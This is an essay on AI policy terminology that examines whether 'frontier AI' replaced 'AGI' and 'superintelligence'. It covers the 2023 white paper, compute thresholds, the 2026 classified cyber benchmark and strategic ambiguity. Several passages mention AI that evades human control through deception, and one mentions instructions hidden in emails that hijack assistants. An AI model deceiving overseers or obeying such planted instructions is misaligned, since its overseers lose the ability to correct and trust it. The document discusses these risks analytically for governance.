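# "Frontier AI" as a policy substitute for "AGI" and "superintelligence"

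## The older words and the arrival of "frontier AI"

"Frontier AI" is a term that governments and AI companies adopted in 2023 for the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually in discussions of the severe harm those models might cause. The harms in question included new biological and chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control, meaning a situation in which people can no longer correct, constrain or switch off an AI system. The last of these worries is a good deal older than the term. Safety advocates, the people and groups who work to reduce catastrophic and existential risk from AI, had long written about it under the names "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "superintelligence". (A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.)

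People dispute whether "frontier AI" was a substitute for "AGI" and "superintelligence". A substitute here is a word used in place of another to refer to the same concern with different connotations, and it need not be deceptive. Both defenders and critics of the term often conflate what it meant, why people chose it and what it caused, even though each needs separate evidence. A definition doesn't show why people chose a term, and even a documented motive doesn't show that anyone in government acted differently because of the word.

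*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, describes two ways the choice of term can affect policy. Broadly, a term brings analogies into a debate and directs attention to some features of a technology over others. The review cites Krafft and colleagues, who found that AI researchers tend to define AI by its technical functions, while policymakers more often define it by human-like performance. They suggested that this might prime policymakers to think about future threats. More narrowly, a statute's definition determines what the law covers. American export rules of the 1990s restricted "high-performance computers", with a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second, but computers improved so quickly that officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade. After the Outer Space Treaty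 banned weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", the Soviet Union developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit.

Both of those examples concern binding rules, but in 2023 "frontier AI" was mostly used to name a taskforce and an industry body and to describe the subject of a summit. For that year, the term's broad effect on what officials noticed and were prepared to take seriously matters more.

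### AGI, superintelligence and their neighbours

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks, although definitions vary. The researcher Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 article on future technologies and their dangers, but it spread through a later book. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on systems with broad abilities at or above the human level, provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he thought this title too controversial and asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", and the book came out under that name in 2005. The new name was also milder than "strong AI", which Goertzel had considered. The opposite of that term,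 "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to people who built existing systems.

Some tact was probably necessary at the time. Human-level AI had been close to taboo in computer science for decades, and the taboo eased only in the mid-2000s, according to the AGI researcher Pei Wang on Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence* page. By 2023 the leading AI companies had made AGI a public goal. OpenAI had published plans for AGI, which it described as systems "generally smarter than humans", and policy researchers routinely called OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic "AGI labs". The term's meaning remained unsettled. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* notes that some prominent computer scientists have argued that large language models already amount to AGI.

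The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of superintelligence in the late 1990s. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, he defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" and left open how anyone would build it. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) tied the word to his name and to the argument that such a system might escape human control. OpenAI also adopted the term in a 2023 post on the governance of superintelligence.

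The term "transformative AI" comes closer to policy language. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funded much early work on AI risk, defined it in 2016 as potential future AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition concerns effects on society, whether one general system or many narrow ones produce them. Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, later proposed a numerical version: software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it wherever it was profitable. Researchers on existential risk used the term, but few others did.

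"Foundation models", by contrast, already exist. They are models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks, such as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Researchers at Stanford University introduced the term in 2021, and European legislators and British officials were using it by 2023. The Institute for Law & AI considers it a more useful policy term than AGI in many contexts, because people can examine existing models and the term doesn't limit how capable later ones might be.

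### Why officials might keep their distance

The clearest early record of official reluctance comes from the United States. In October 2016 the White House published a report on the future of AI. It described a "dystopian vision", which it said had long featured in science fiction, of super-intelligent machines that exceed human control and, at worst, leave people extinct. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long worked on the problem), reproduces the report's conclusion that fears about a distant "super-intelligent General AI" should have little influence on government policy at the time. President Obama took a similar line in an interview with *Wired*, quoted by the World Economic Forum (2016). He said most people were worrying about whether a machine would take their job, not about the singularity,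 a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence runs far ahead of human understanding.

The American officials used the older vocabulary in 2016, then set the subject aside, apparently because it seemed remote. This makes it hard to know how much of the resistance was to the words and how much was to the idea. The British case makes this even harder to judge, because the UK government used the term "AGI" in an official strategy in 2021, two years before "frontier AI" arrived. The *National AI Strategy* included a section on AI risk, safety and long-term development, and stated that the government took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned" AGI, meaning AGI whose goals diverge from those of people.

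Still, people who dealt with officials thought the older words were a handicap. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* (Guest, 2023), written for colleagues who try to influence government policy on extreme risks, reports that many people find "AGI" off-putting because it feels like science fiction, and that some in the AI ethics community regard it as marketing hype from developers. Oliver Guest expected "superintelligence" to sound weird to many people and to be polarising, since it refers so explicitly to future systems. These are a practitioner's impressions, not survey results, but they show what advisers believed in 2023.

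The Institute for Law & AI adds that perceiving a technology as far off can delay regulation even when the perception is wrong. Critics also object in principle to policy built on forecasts. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar lists their objections that such work amplifies hype, draws attention away from present harms and treats a particular technological future as settled. Lazar defends anticipatory work within limits, but an official who wanted to avoid these charges would still have had a reason to look for another word.

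### From frontier technology to "frontier AI"

The adjective "frontier" had a long history of mostly positive use before it was applied to AI. Brigitte Nerlich (2023), of the University of Nottingham, traced this history in *Frontier AI*, a post on the blog Making Science Public. The *Oxford English Dictionary* defines the adjective as "at the forefront or cutting edge of research or technology". Its first example, from an American ordnance magazine in 1955, refers to guided missiles, and another, from 2018, lists AI with blockchain and biometrics as promising "frontier technologies". Nerlich connects the usage to an American tradition that runs from the settlement of the West through Vannevar Bush's "endless frontier" for science to *Star Trek*.

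She then searched Nexis, a news database, for the whole phrase and found the first clear uses in 2018. In March of that year, *China Daily* reported that China's science minister, Wan Gang, had promised to train experts for "key and frontier AI-related science issues". In April, *CIO Magazine* described China as leading in "frontier AI research such as deep learning". The scholarly database Scopus returned only nine articles with the phrase, the earliest a 2019 paper by Chinese authors on AI in medicine. Another Chinese paper from 2019, on finance, counted expert systems among "frontier artificial intelligence technologies", although such systems date back decades.

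Nerlich calls these early meanings quite neutral and notes that more research is needed. In most of them, "frontier" describes research or a loose group of technologies. Unlike the later term, none of them marks out a class of AI models or treats the frontier as a place where special dangers begin.

The policy term took hold in the summer of 2023. On 6 July a group of 24 researchers published *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper on how governments might regulate the most dangerous future models. The paper refers to "what we term 'frontier AI' models", which suggests that the researchers thought they were giving the phrase their own meaning. On 26 July OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safe development of such models. The White House also referred to frontier models that month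 in its document on voluntary safety commitments by AI companies.

The British government followed. In April it had announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. On 7 September the taskforce's first progress report renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), "given these potentially significant frontier risks". Its examples of such risks were that a system approaching human ability at writing software could worsen cyber threats, and one better at modelling biology could worsen biological threats. Ian Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, had written of "God-like AI" before his appointment. According to the European University Institute, those behind Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that autumn and the G7's parallel initiative presented the rise of "frontier AI" as a historical turning point for humankind.

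The taskforce's renaming is the best-documented case of one of these terms replacing another. The term it replaced was "foundation model"; "AGI" had never been in the name. If anything, the new name was more alarming, because a foundation model is just a kind of model, whereas the taskforce tied "frontier" to risk. "Frontier AI" may still have displaced "AGI" elsewhere, in speeches or in the way advisers talked, but the taskforce's name is poor evidence for that.

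### Two senses of the word

From the beginning, people used "frontier AI" in two senses. In the relative sense, it means the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, whatever they can do. In the danger-based sense, it means highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety.

Anderljung and colleagues used the danger-based definition, while the companies in the Frontier Model Forum defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. The British government used both kinds of definition within two months. Its September announcement of the renamed taskforce, which Nerlich quotes, took the danger-based definition almost word for word from a blog post by three of the white paper's authors. For the summit, the government defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that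 "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's *Informative preparatory papers on state of frontier AI and potential safety risks* (2023) repeated this definition for clients. The government's introduction to the summit also used the term more loosely, for the most recent advances in AI.

The difference affected which models counted. Guest, who preferred the relative sense, thought that GPT-4, OpenAI's best public model, would likely qualify in 2023 but would stop qualifying once something much more powerful appeared. The Gradient Institute (2023), an Australian research organisation, said that the GPT-4 available to paying ChatGPT users did not qualify, because it was neither among the most advanced models in existence nor dangerous enough. It said that an early version OpenAI kept in-house did qualify. The relative sense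 remains in common use. For example, the American think tank Third Way explains that the models considered frontier are "constantly changing" as developers train new ones.

### Did OpenAI coin it?

In October 2023, shortly before the summit, Jack Stilgoe complained that the government had let the industry set the agenda. Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI who took part in the summit, said as evidence that OpenAI had coined "frontier AI". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, asked for his source. Ó hÉigeartaigh said the first proper definition he could find was in the July white paper, which had a few OpenAI co-authors "but predominantly others", and that he understood the phrase had been in use earlier.

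Ó hÉigeartaigh seems to be right on the narrow point. The uses that Nerlich found in 2018 show that OpenAI did not invent the phrase in 2023, and nothing in the exchange shows that the company was the first to apply it to a class of models. Stilgoe's underlying complaint is harder to dismiss. Only four of the paper's 24 authors gave OpenAI as an affiliation, and a fifth worked on it as a contractor for the company. But the paper credits three people with contributing the most to its writing, research, convening and direction, and two of them, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, were at OpenAI. The third, Markus Anderljung, was at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. OpenAI also published the paper on its website. Google DeepMind and Microsoft had staff among the authors as well.

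The companies therefore helped define and spread the term, along with academics and policy researchers. Whether this made the term serve the companies' interests depends on what governments then did with it, so knowing who coined it doesn't settle the question.

### Three tests and four views

To call "frontier AI" a substitute for "AGI" or "superintelligence" is to make three claims, and each needs its own test.

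To be a substitute for "AGI" and "superintelligence", "frontier AI" must refer to the same concern. If officials had only chemical weapons and cyberattacks in mind when they used the term, they had changed the subject as well as the word. The concerns overlapped somewhat from the start, since Anderljung and colleagues included evading human control among their examples of dangerous capabilities. Evidence that this concern survived after governments adopted the term would have to come from official texts.

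Somebody must also have chosen the term for its connotations. The best evidence would be a statement by a person who made the choice. Guest comes close when he says that "frontier" seems to be popular in Washington, at least among Democrats, and cites John F. Kennedy's "New Frontier" and the proposed Endless Frontier Act. But he was writing after the term had caught on, and he recommended it chiefly for talking about the most advanced models of the moment. Anderljung and colleagues avoided "general-purpose AI" because readers might confuse their use of the term with its use in the European Union's AI Act.

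Finally, the term must have affected its audience differently than the older words would have, perhaps by making officials more willing to act or the public less alarmed. This is the hardest claim to establish, because interest in AI rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Governments that had ignored AGI in 2016 might have paid attention in 2023 under any name. A word may also fail to have the effect it was chosen for, or reassure people even though it was chosen for technical reasons.

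There are four views of the term. Some policy researchers hold that "frontier AI" was not a substitute for "AGI" or "superintelligence", because it named a class of models that regulators could identify and act on. Others, particularly among those who advise governments on extreme risks, see it as a tactful substitute and approve of it because it let officials discuss serious dangers without seeming to talk about science fiction. Critics of the AI industry hold that it made both speculation about the future and the interests of a few companies look like technical matters. Some safety advocates hold that it hid their actual fear, that companies were trying to build systems more capable than people and might lose control of them.

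## The view that "frontier AI" named something regulators could act on

A government that wants to prevent harm from AI models has to decide which models its rules cover, preferably before companies release them. Some policy researchers hold that "frontier AI" met this need and "AGI" did not. They argue that the term identified models by their type and potential harm, which officials can investigate without first settling whether a machine has matched human intelligence. If they are right, "frontier AI" was not a euphemism for AGI, because it named something else. Their best support is the July 2023 white paper in which Anderljung and colleagues defined the term.

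### The parts of the definition

The definition covers only foundation models, so it leaves out narrow systems, including dangerous ones. Anderljung and colleagues cite a drug-discovery system that scientists used to search for highly toxic molecules. It generated more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues thought more targeted laws should cover such a system because its developer intends the harm or can at least foresee it, while the developer of a general model may not know that it has a dangerous ability.

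The definition also covers models that "could" have dangerous capabilities, as well as those that do. Many of the white paper's precautions, such as assessing risks before training starts, only make sense before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. The word "could" was especially important in 2023 because the class had no confirmed members. The white paper said that the models then in use did not yet appear to have severe enough capabilities, but that it was prudent to assume the next generation might. The term therefore anticipated models only about one generation away, whereas the White House in 2016 had treated general AI as a distant prospect.

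"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" counts a capability as dangerous if it could cause significant physical harm or the disruption of key functions of society on a global scale, whether through misuse or by accident. The paper acknowledges uncertainty about exactly where to draw the line, and gives four examples of capabilities that might cross it: enabling a non-expert to design and make new biological or chemical weapons; producing highly persuasive, individually tailored disinformation with very little instruction; offensive cyber capabilities that could cause catastrophic harm; and evading human control through deception and obfuscation.

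The last example is an old worry among people who wrote about AGI. In a footnote, the researchers wrote that future systems able and inclined to deceive their users could be extremely hard to control. They did not know whether models would develop that way but thought it "rash to dismiss the possibility". They cited Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* and Joseph Carlsmith's report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, among other works. Since the concerns behind "frontier AI" and "AGI" partly overlapped, the view that "frontier AI" was not a substitute for "AGI" has to rest on how its definition works.

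### Why these models needed rules of their own

Many existing and proposed AI rules in 2023 applied to particular settings, such as law enforcement or critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues argued that such rules would miss some of the most severe risks from frontier models because of unexpected capabilities, unsafe deployment and proliferation.

Capabilities can be unexpected because the usual measures of progress do not predict them. A language model's error on its training task falls fairly smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but specific skills can improve abruptly. Researchers had seen this in tasks as different as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Some critics called these jumps a mirage, arguing that a test that accepts only exact answers will show a sudden leap where a test with partial credit shows steady progress.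 The white paper replied that exact results are often what matters, and that nobody knows in advance which partial-credit measure will give the right forecast. Users also discover abilities after release. For instance, they found that language models solve problems better when told to reason step by step.

Deployment is unsafe because developers have no reliable way to make a model behave only as they intend. They can train it to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts that get around the training, and an attacker can hide instructions in an email that an AI assistant will later read. Whether an output does harm may also depend on facts the developer can't see, such as whether the person asking for good copy works in corporate communications or is a propagandist.

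Models proliferate because running one costs far less than creating one. In 2023, the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create, but many more people could afford to run a published or stolen one. That February, Meta let researchers apply for access to its language model, LLaMA. Within a week, people had posted its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on several websites.

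Each problem makes the others worse. A company might release a model with a dangerous ability that nobody has noticed and that its safeguards don't cover, and criminals might have copies before anyone finds out. Rules on how hospitals or police forces use AI would come too late, so the researchers wanted oversight to begin during development. They proposed safety standards, reporting requirements that would show regulators what companies were building, and ways to enforce compliance. Enforcement could include requiring a licence to release a frontier model and possibly to develop one. The researchers would have required licences only for the highest-risk activities, and they warned that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers more than the risk justified.

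This argument applies even to a model that is much worse than people at most kinds of work, because its capabilities can still surprise its developer, its safeguards can fail, and it can leak onto the internet. This is the best reason to think the researchers needed a category other than AGI, whatever they thought of the word.

### No stated reason for avoiding "AGI"

Anderljung and colleagues explained why they avoided "general-purpose AI", the EU AI Act's term for a related but broader class. They gave no comparable reason for avoiding "AGI", and did not consider it as an option in either the main text or the appendix on definitions. The abbreviation appears only in three footnotes about what surveyed experts thought "AGI labs" should do, and in the titles of two works in the bibliography.

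Jonas Schuett, one of the white paper's 24 authors, was the lead author of one of those two works and the sole author of the other. He therefore wrote about "AGI labs" in May 2023 and co-authored a paper about "frontier AI" in July. This could suggest that "frontier AI" was a tactful substitute chosen for a different audience. But the papers also had different subjects. The May papers were about how particular companies should govern themselves, and "AGI labs" was a common name for those companies, while the July paper was about which models a law should cover. The white paper doesn't explain why it leaves out "AGI", so it can't show on its own which reading is right.

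### Capabilities and breadth

*Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, a 2023 discussion paper by the UK Government Office for Science, focuses on capabilities rather than AGI. It carries a notice that it is not a statement of government policy. According to paragraph 36, a model's risks and opportunities come from its capabilities and how people use it, not from the breadth of tasks at which it can match human performance. A future model that far surpassed people in some tasks but lagged behind in others would probably not count as AGI, but it could still present very real risks. The paper therefore concludes that "a focus on the concept of AGI may not be productive".

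This argument is about concepts and contains no claim that "AGI" sounded too strange or alarming. The officials did not avoid the term, since they gave AGI its own section.

The argument is convincing against anyone who would wait for AGI before worrying. A model that helps someone make a pathogen is dangerous whether or not it can also run a business. But some harms, possibly including loss of control, may still require a very general system. The UK Government paper reports that many experts consider an existential threat from AI highly unlikely. For such a threat to arise, AI systems would have to outpace mitigations, gain control over critical systems and prevent people from switching them off. A system with only one outstanding skill seems unlikely to manage all this. It would presumably have to plan, exploit software, anticipate how people would try to stop it, and combine these abilities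 with little help.

Paragraph 26 lists what future systems would need to become more generally capable, including better planning and reasoning, more autonomy and some capacity to improve themselves after deployment. Paragraph 37 adds that most definitions of AGI would require these capabilities. The abilities that would make loss of control plausible are therefore much the same as those that would bring a system close to AGI, so officials monitoring for loss-of-control risk would also be monitoring progress toward AGI.

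A defender of paragraph 36 can answer that officials should test for those abilities, and the paper recommends finding metrics for them. This is a good answer for a regulator, because an evaluator can measure how long a model works without supervision, while experts disagree about what would count as AGI. Still, separate tests may miss what abilities make possible in combination, and they measure a model only at one moment. If AI systems began to build better AI systems, which then did the same (recursive self-improvement), part of the danger would be speed, since a model could pass every test a few weeks before a much more capable successor failed them.

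Paragraph 36 also fits poorly with the white paper. Anderljung and colleagues limited their definition to foundation models largely because nobody can exhaustively test a model that might be good at almost anything. They evidently saw breadth as a source of risk, but did not require it to be human-level. This suggests a more modest argument that holds up better under the test: breadth matters to risk, but the point at which AI matches human breadth is a bad place to start regulating.

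### Turning a concept into a legal test

Anderljung and colleagues considered their own definition of "frontier AI" too imprecise for regulation, which is awkward if the term was meant to give regulators something to act on. They said so in the main text and devoted an appendix to the problem. They wrote that a developer should ideally be able to tell whether a rule covers a model before building it, but no one had a rigorous way to predict which models would turn out to be dangerous.

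The researchers considered several ways a law could define the models it covers. It could cover any foundation model trained with more than a set amount of computation, for example 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). By their estimate, training on that scale would have cost nearly $100 million or more in computing power, and perhaps no model had reached it. Such a threshold is simple and objective, and developers know in advance whether they will cross it. But as algorithms improve, models below the threshold become more capable every year. Alternatively, a law could cover every model likely to outperform the best one already shown to be safe. Such comparisons are difficult because a model can be ahead in one respect and behind in another. The researchers found none of the options fully satisfying. Some would have preferred to drop danger from the definition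 and cover any development that pushes at the limit of AI capabilities, which amounts to the relative sense of the term.

Lawyers may find the vagueness of the term less of a problem than it seems. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a common division of labour in which a legislature defines a category in broad terms and an agency writes a detailed test that it can update. A concept can be good enough for the legislature's definition even if it is not yet precise enough for the agency's test.

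President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, followed that pattern. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its three examples of such tasks were helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The list is very close to the white paper's, except that it omits disinformation, and its last item repeats the white paper's wording almost exactly, so the drafters had probably read the white paper or shared a source with it. Until the Department of Commerce wrote a technical definition, the order's reporting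 rules applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

Other lawmakers also used computation thresholds. California's SB 1047, in the version that the state senate passed in May 2024, covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and any others likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much computation. The final version removed the performance test and added a minimum training cost of $100 million, and the governor then vetoed the bill. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the European Commission can add models below that threshold. *Legal Considerations* warns that a rule based on any such threshold can drift from its purpose, because computation is a proxy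 for capability, which is itself a proxy for danger.

These measures support the claim that officials could work with the concept, but they offer less support for the label, because none of them used "frontier AI" as its operative legal term. The American order used "dual-use foundation model", the Californian bill "covered model", and the European law "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Any of the words in "highly capable general foundation model" could have served as the label. The drafters needed a class of models defined by something other than human equivalence.

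### The classified benchmark of 2026

AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the 2023 *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* as defunct. Its successor on this point, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, does use the label. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model qualifies, in consultation with other officials.

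Participation is voluntary for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model under development meets the designation. If the model does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the company and the government can choose those partners together. The order does not allow these provisions to be read as requiring a licence.

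In one respect the order is closer to the white paper's idea than the computation thresholds were, because agencies examine what a model can do. Anderljung and colleagues had considered letting an expert regulator list dangerous capabilities and revise the list over time, but worried that developers would not know in advance which models the rules covered. The 2026 order addresses that worry only for companies that take part and ask. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* describes "frontier models" as the latest and most advanced large models, but the world's best model at mathematics could still fall short of a cyber threshold. That relative sense may return in practice, however. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only top-tier products from American developers.

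Outsiders can't check how officials apply the test, because it is secret. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House called the framework complete in early August, but the benchmarks and thresholds are classified and officials would not publish the rest. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found in mid-October that the framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear which models it covered. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) accepts that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect, but points out that researchers, journalists and smaller companies then can't know where the threshold lies or whether officials apply it consistently.

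De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable in principle, but objects that without published thresholds and deadlines the review is left to officials' discretion. She notes that export-control rules have long published figures such as encryption key lengths while the government kept its assessment methods secret. She also reports that while officials were drafting the framework, an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days and OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks. Governments can evidently act on frontier models without an agreed definition, which weakens the claim that a workable category made action possible.

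The order's benchmark also covers only one of the white paper's four dangers. It omits weapons, disinformation and evading human control, the last of which the 2023 order had included. A columnist at Semafor argues that no laboratory or government agency can address the fear that AI might become too powerful for humanity to control. Anderljung and colleagues, by contrast, wanted developers to assess how reliably a model does what people intend and whether it can deceive its evaluators to escape oversight, though they expected this to be harder than testing for dangerous capabilities. Their concept of frontier AI allowed for such assessments, but the American government adopted the term in 2026 without requiring them.

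## The view that it was a tactful substitute, and useful for that reason

Some people who advise governments on extreme risks would accept that "frontier AI" was partly a tactful choice and defend it for that reason. Officials have little time and a reputation to protect, and a minister who talks about superintelligence may look foolish to colleagues and the press. But much of what safety advocates wanted from governments in 2023 made sense whatever the danger was. Governments needed people who could test unreleased models, whether they feared terrorists using chatbots or an AI that nobody could switch off. An adviser who insisted on the word "superintelligence" would have been asking officials to accept a forecast about future AI before they could agree to test current models.

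This defence combines tact with ambiguity. A tactful word keeps the meaning and avoids unwelcome associations, whereas two listeners can understand an ambiguous word differently, and each may think the other agrees with them. For the most part, Oliver Guest's advice to his colleagues was tactful without being ambiguous.

### Guest's advice on six terms

In *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, Guest compared six terms by how well they capture the kind of system the speaker has in mind and whether they have unnecessarily negative connotations for the audience.

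| Term | What Guest took it to refer to | How he expected it to come across |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | The few most advanced models at a given moment | Suggests discovery and innovation; may make the speaker seem sympathetic to industry |
| Advanced AI | Unclear until the speaker defines "advanced" | Neutral and free of jargon |
| General-purpose AI | Systems that can do a wide range of tasks, including GPT-4 | Less like science fiction than "AGI", and less associated with safety advocates |
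| AGI | Systems that can do a wide range of tasks at a higher level than GPT-4 | Like science fiction to many people, and like marketing to some |
| Transformative AI | AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution | Jargon, which may confuse a wide audience but avoids hype |
| Superintelligence | Systems much smarter than people | Weird or like science fiction to many people, and polarising |

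Guest thought the last two were typically worse than the others for people without a technical background. His default was "advanced AI". "Frontier AI" had the drawback of leaving out models behind the frontier, which could also become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe and which more people would be able to use. One person told him that "frontier" reminded them of American expansion and colonialism.

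Guest cites Kennedy's "New Frontier" and the Endless Frontier Act as evidence that the word "frontier" is well received in Washington. These examples show that politicians liked the word enough to use it for their own initiatives, but Guest gave no example of an official who responded better to "frontier AI" than to "AGI".

Guest also had a reason for restraint unrelated to embarrassment, which was that dramatic terms may make the technology more attractive. If more people believe that AGI is possible, more of them may try to build it. Guest thought "God-like AI" might be rhetorically powerful, but could also make some people want their own side to have it first because it suggests extreme power. A duller term would then be safer even with officials who take AGI seriously. Guest conceded that this mattered less after November 2022, when attention to AGI rose sharply anyway.

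Three specialists in AI governance commented on Guest's draft. One of them, whom Guest names as Ben Garfinkel, mostly disliked "AGI" because it sounded specific but he didn't really know what it meant, and he said it had "some baggage". He was also wary of any term that suggests a single threshold at which AI becomes catastrophically dangerous, and preferred to talk about risks from increasingly advanced systems. The second specialist used "frontier AI" for the most advanced systems of the day but kept "AGI" for systems that roughly surpass human general intelligence. The third often said "highly capable foundation model", which many policy audiences were coming to understand, and sometimes "frontier model", especially after the companies announced the Frontier Model Forum.

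Garfinkel's comment is the most informative about where the term came from. He was the director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and *Webinar: How Should Frontier AI Models be Regulated?* lists Markus Anderljung, a lead author of the July white paper, as GovAI's head of policy. Anderljung and colleagues thanked Garfinkel for his feedback. But Garfinkel's main complaints about "AGI" concern its meaning, and he mentions its "baggage" only in passing. That puts him closer to the people who think "frontier AI" named something regulators could act on. The third specialist's habit suggests an even simpler motive: people adopt a word because others are using it.

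Guest's post can't show why companies or governments chose the term. He wrote in a personal capacity, after the Frontier Model Forum's launch and apparently before 7 September, since he still called Ian Hogarth's organisation the Foundation Model Taskforce. He said industry seemed to have converged on "frontier" by then. He assumed that the Forum used the word partly for its positive connotations, which was an informed guess about other people's motives.

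### How one word can serve people who disagree

One theory of why an unclear word can be useful comes from research on organisations. In 1984 the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg disputed the standard advice that people in organisations should always communicate clearly. In a passage quoted in *Clarity and ambiguity*, he argued that a communicator has "multiple, often conflicting goals" and tries to satisfy them all rather than achieve any one in full. Strategic ambiguity, which Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) define as ambiguity in the communication of goals, can help a communicator do this.

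Eisenberg credited it with three effects. It promotes "unified diversity", in which people unite behind the same words while each keeps their own interpretation. It helps organisations change. It also amplifies what listeners already believe about a speaker and preserves the position of those who have power.

"Frontier AI" could have had all three effects. An official who takes it to mean "the newest products" and a safety advocate who takes it to mean "forerunners of superintelligence" can both sign a statement that governments should test frontier AI, since each expects the tests to deal with their own concern. A government that had set superintelligence aside in 2016 could begin testing without announcing that it had changed its mind. The third effect could arise when AI companies talk about frontier risks, which may sound like caution to listeners who trust them and like a sales pitch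 to those who don't. Because the term commits the companies to little, they can decide later what they meant by it.

Public bodies may find this kind of language especially useful because they usually have to satisfy more groups than companies do. *Strategic ambiguity in communicating public sector change* applies Eisenberg's theory to New Zealand's major science-funding agency and argues that communicators may use ambiguity to manage competing demands and encourage varied responses.

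The Frontier AI Taskforce had a similarly mixed group to satisfy. Its first advisory board included the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, a family doctor named Helen Stokes-Lampard, and Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). The taskforce's September report describes Stokes-Lampard as someone who could speak to "critical uses of frontier AI on the frontlines of society", such as the effect of chatbots on everyday diagnosis. Frontier AI here means new products. The report later introduces a partner, ARC Evals, which assesses "catastrophic risks from frontier AI systems" and had tested whether models could replicate and adapt on their own. An advocate could reasonably read this as early work on loss of control. The report uses the same term in both senses, and nobody on the board had to choose between them.

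This doesn't show that anyone planned the ambiguity. The white paper and the Frontier Model Forum had defined the term in two different ways that July, and officials may have picked up both senses. Guest wanted speakers to be clear about which systems they meant, and suggested "future frontier AI" for the leading models of later years. If officials had followed that advice, the two readings would have been harder to confuse.

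Ambiguity also postpones disagreements that somebody eventually has to settle. Jarzabkowski and colleagues describe rival research that treats ambiguity as a lasting obstacle to joint action, because people who do not know what is wrong cannot fix it. With "frontier AI", people disagree again when a government decides what to test for. The benchmark in President Trump's 2026 order covers only cyber capabilities. That would suit an official concerned about the newest products, but an advocate who had supported testing to watch for loss of control would get much less than they expected.

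### Hogarth's change of vocabulary

Hogarth's language changed a great deal between April and September 2023. In April he was an investor who had backed more than 50 AI start-ups and held a small stake in Anthropic. In *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, an essay for the *Financial Times*, Hogarth (2023) rejected "AGI" as too weak. "A three-letter acronym doesn't capture the enormity of what AGI would represent," he wrote, so he called it "God-like AI". He meant a superintelligent computer that learns and develops autonomously and can transform the world around it, and he warned that it could bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". As a thought experiment, he imagined confining all attempts to build it to one highly secure facility and banning them everywhere else.

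The phrase divided even sympathetic readers. In the comments on a copy of the essay on LessWrong, a forum popular with safety advocates, one reader called the phrase sensationalist and said it gave critics an easy target. Another defended it as a short but accurate description of abilities traditionally attributed to gods.

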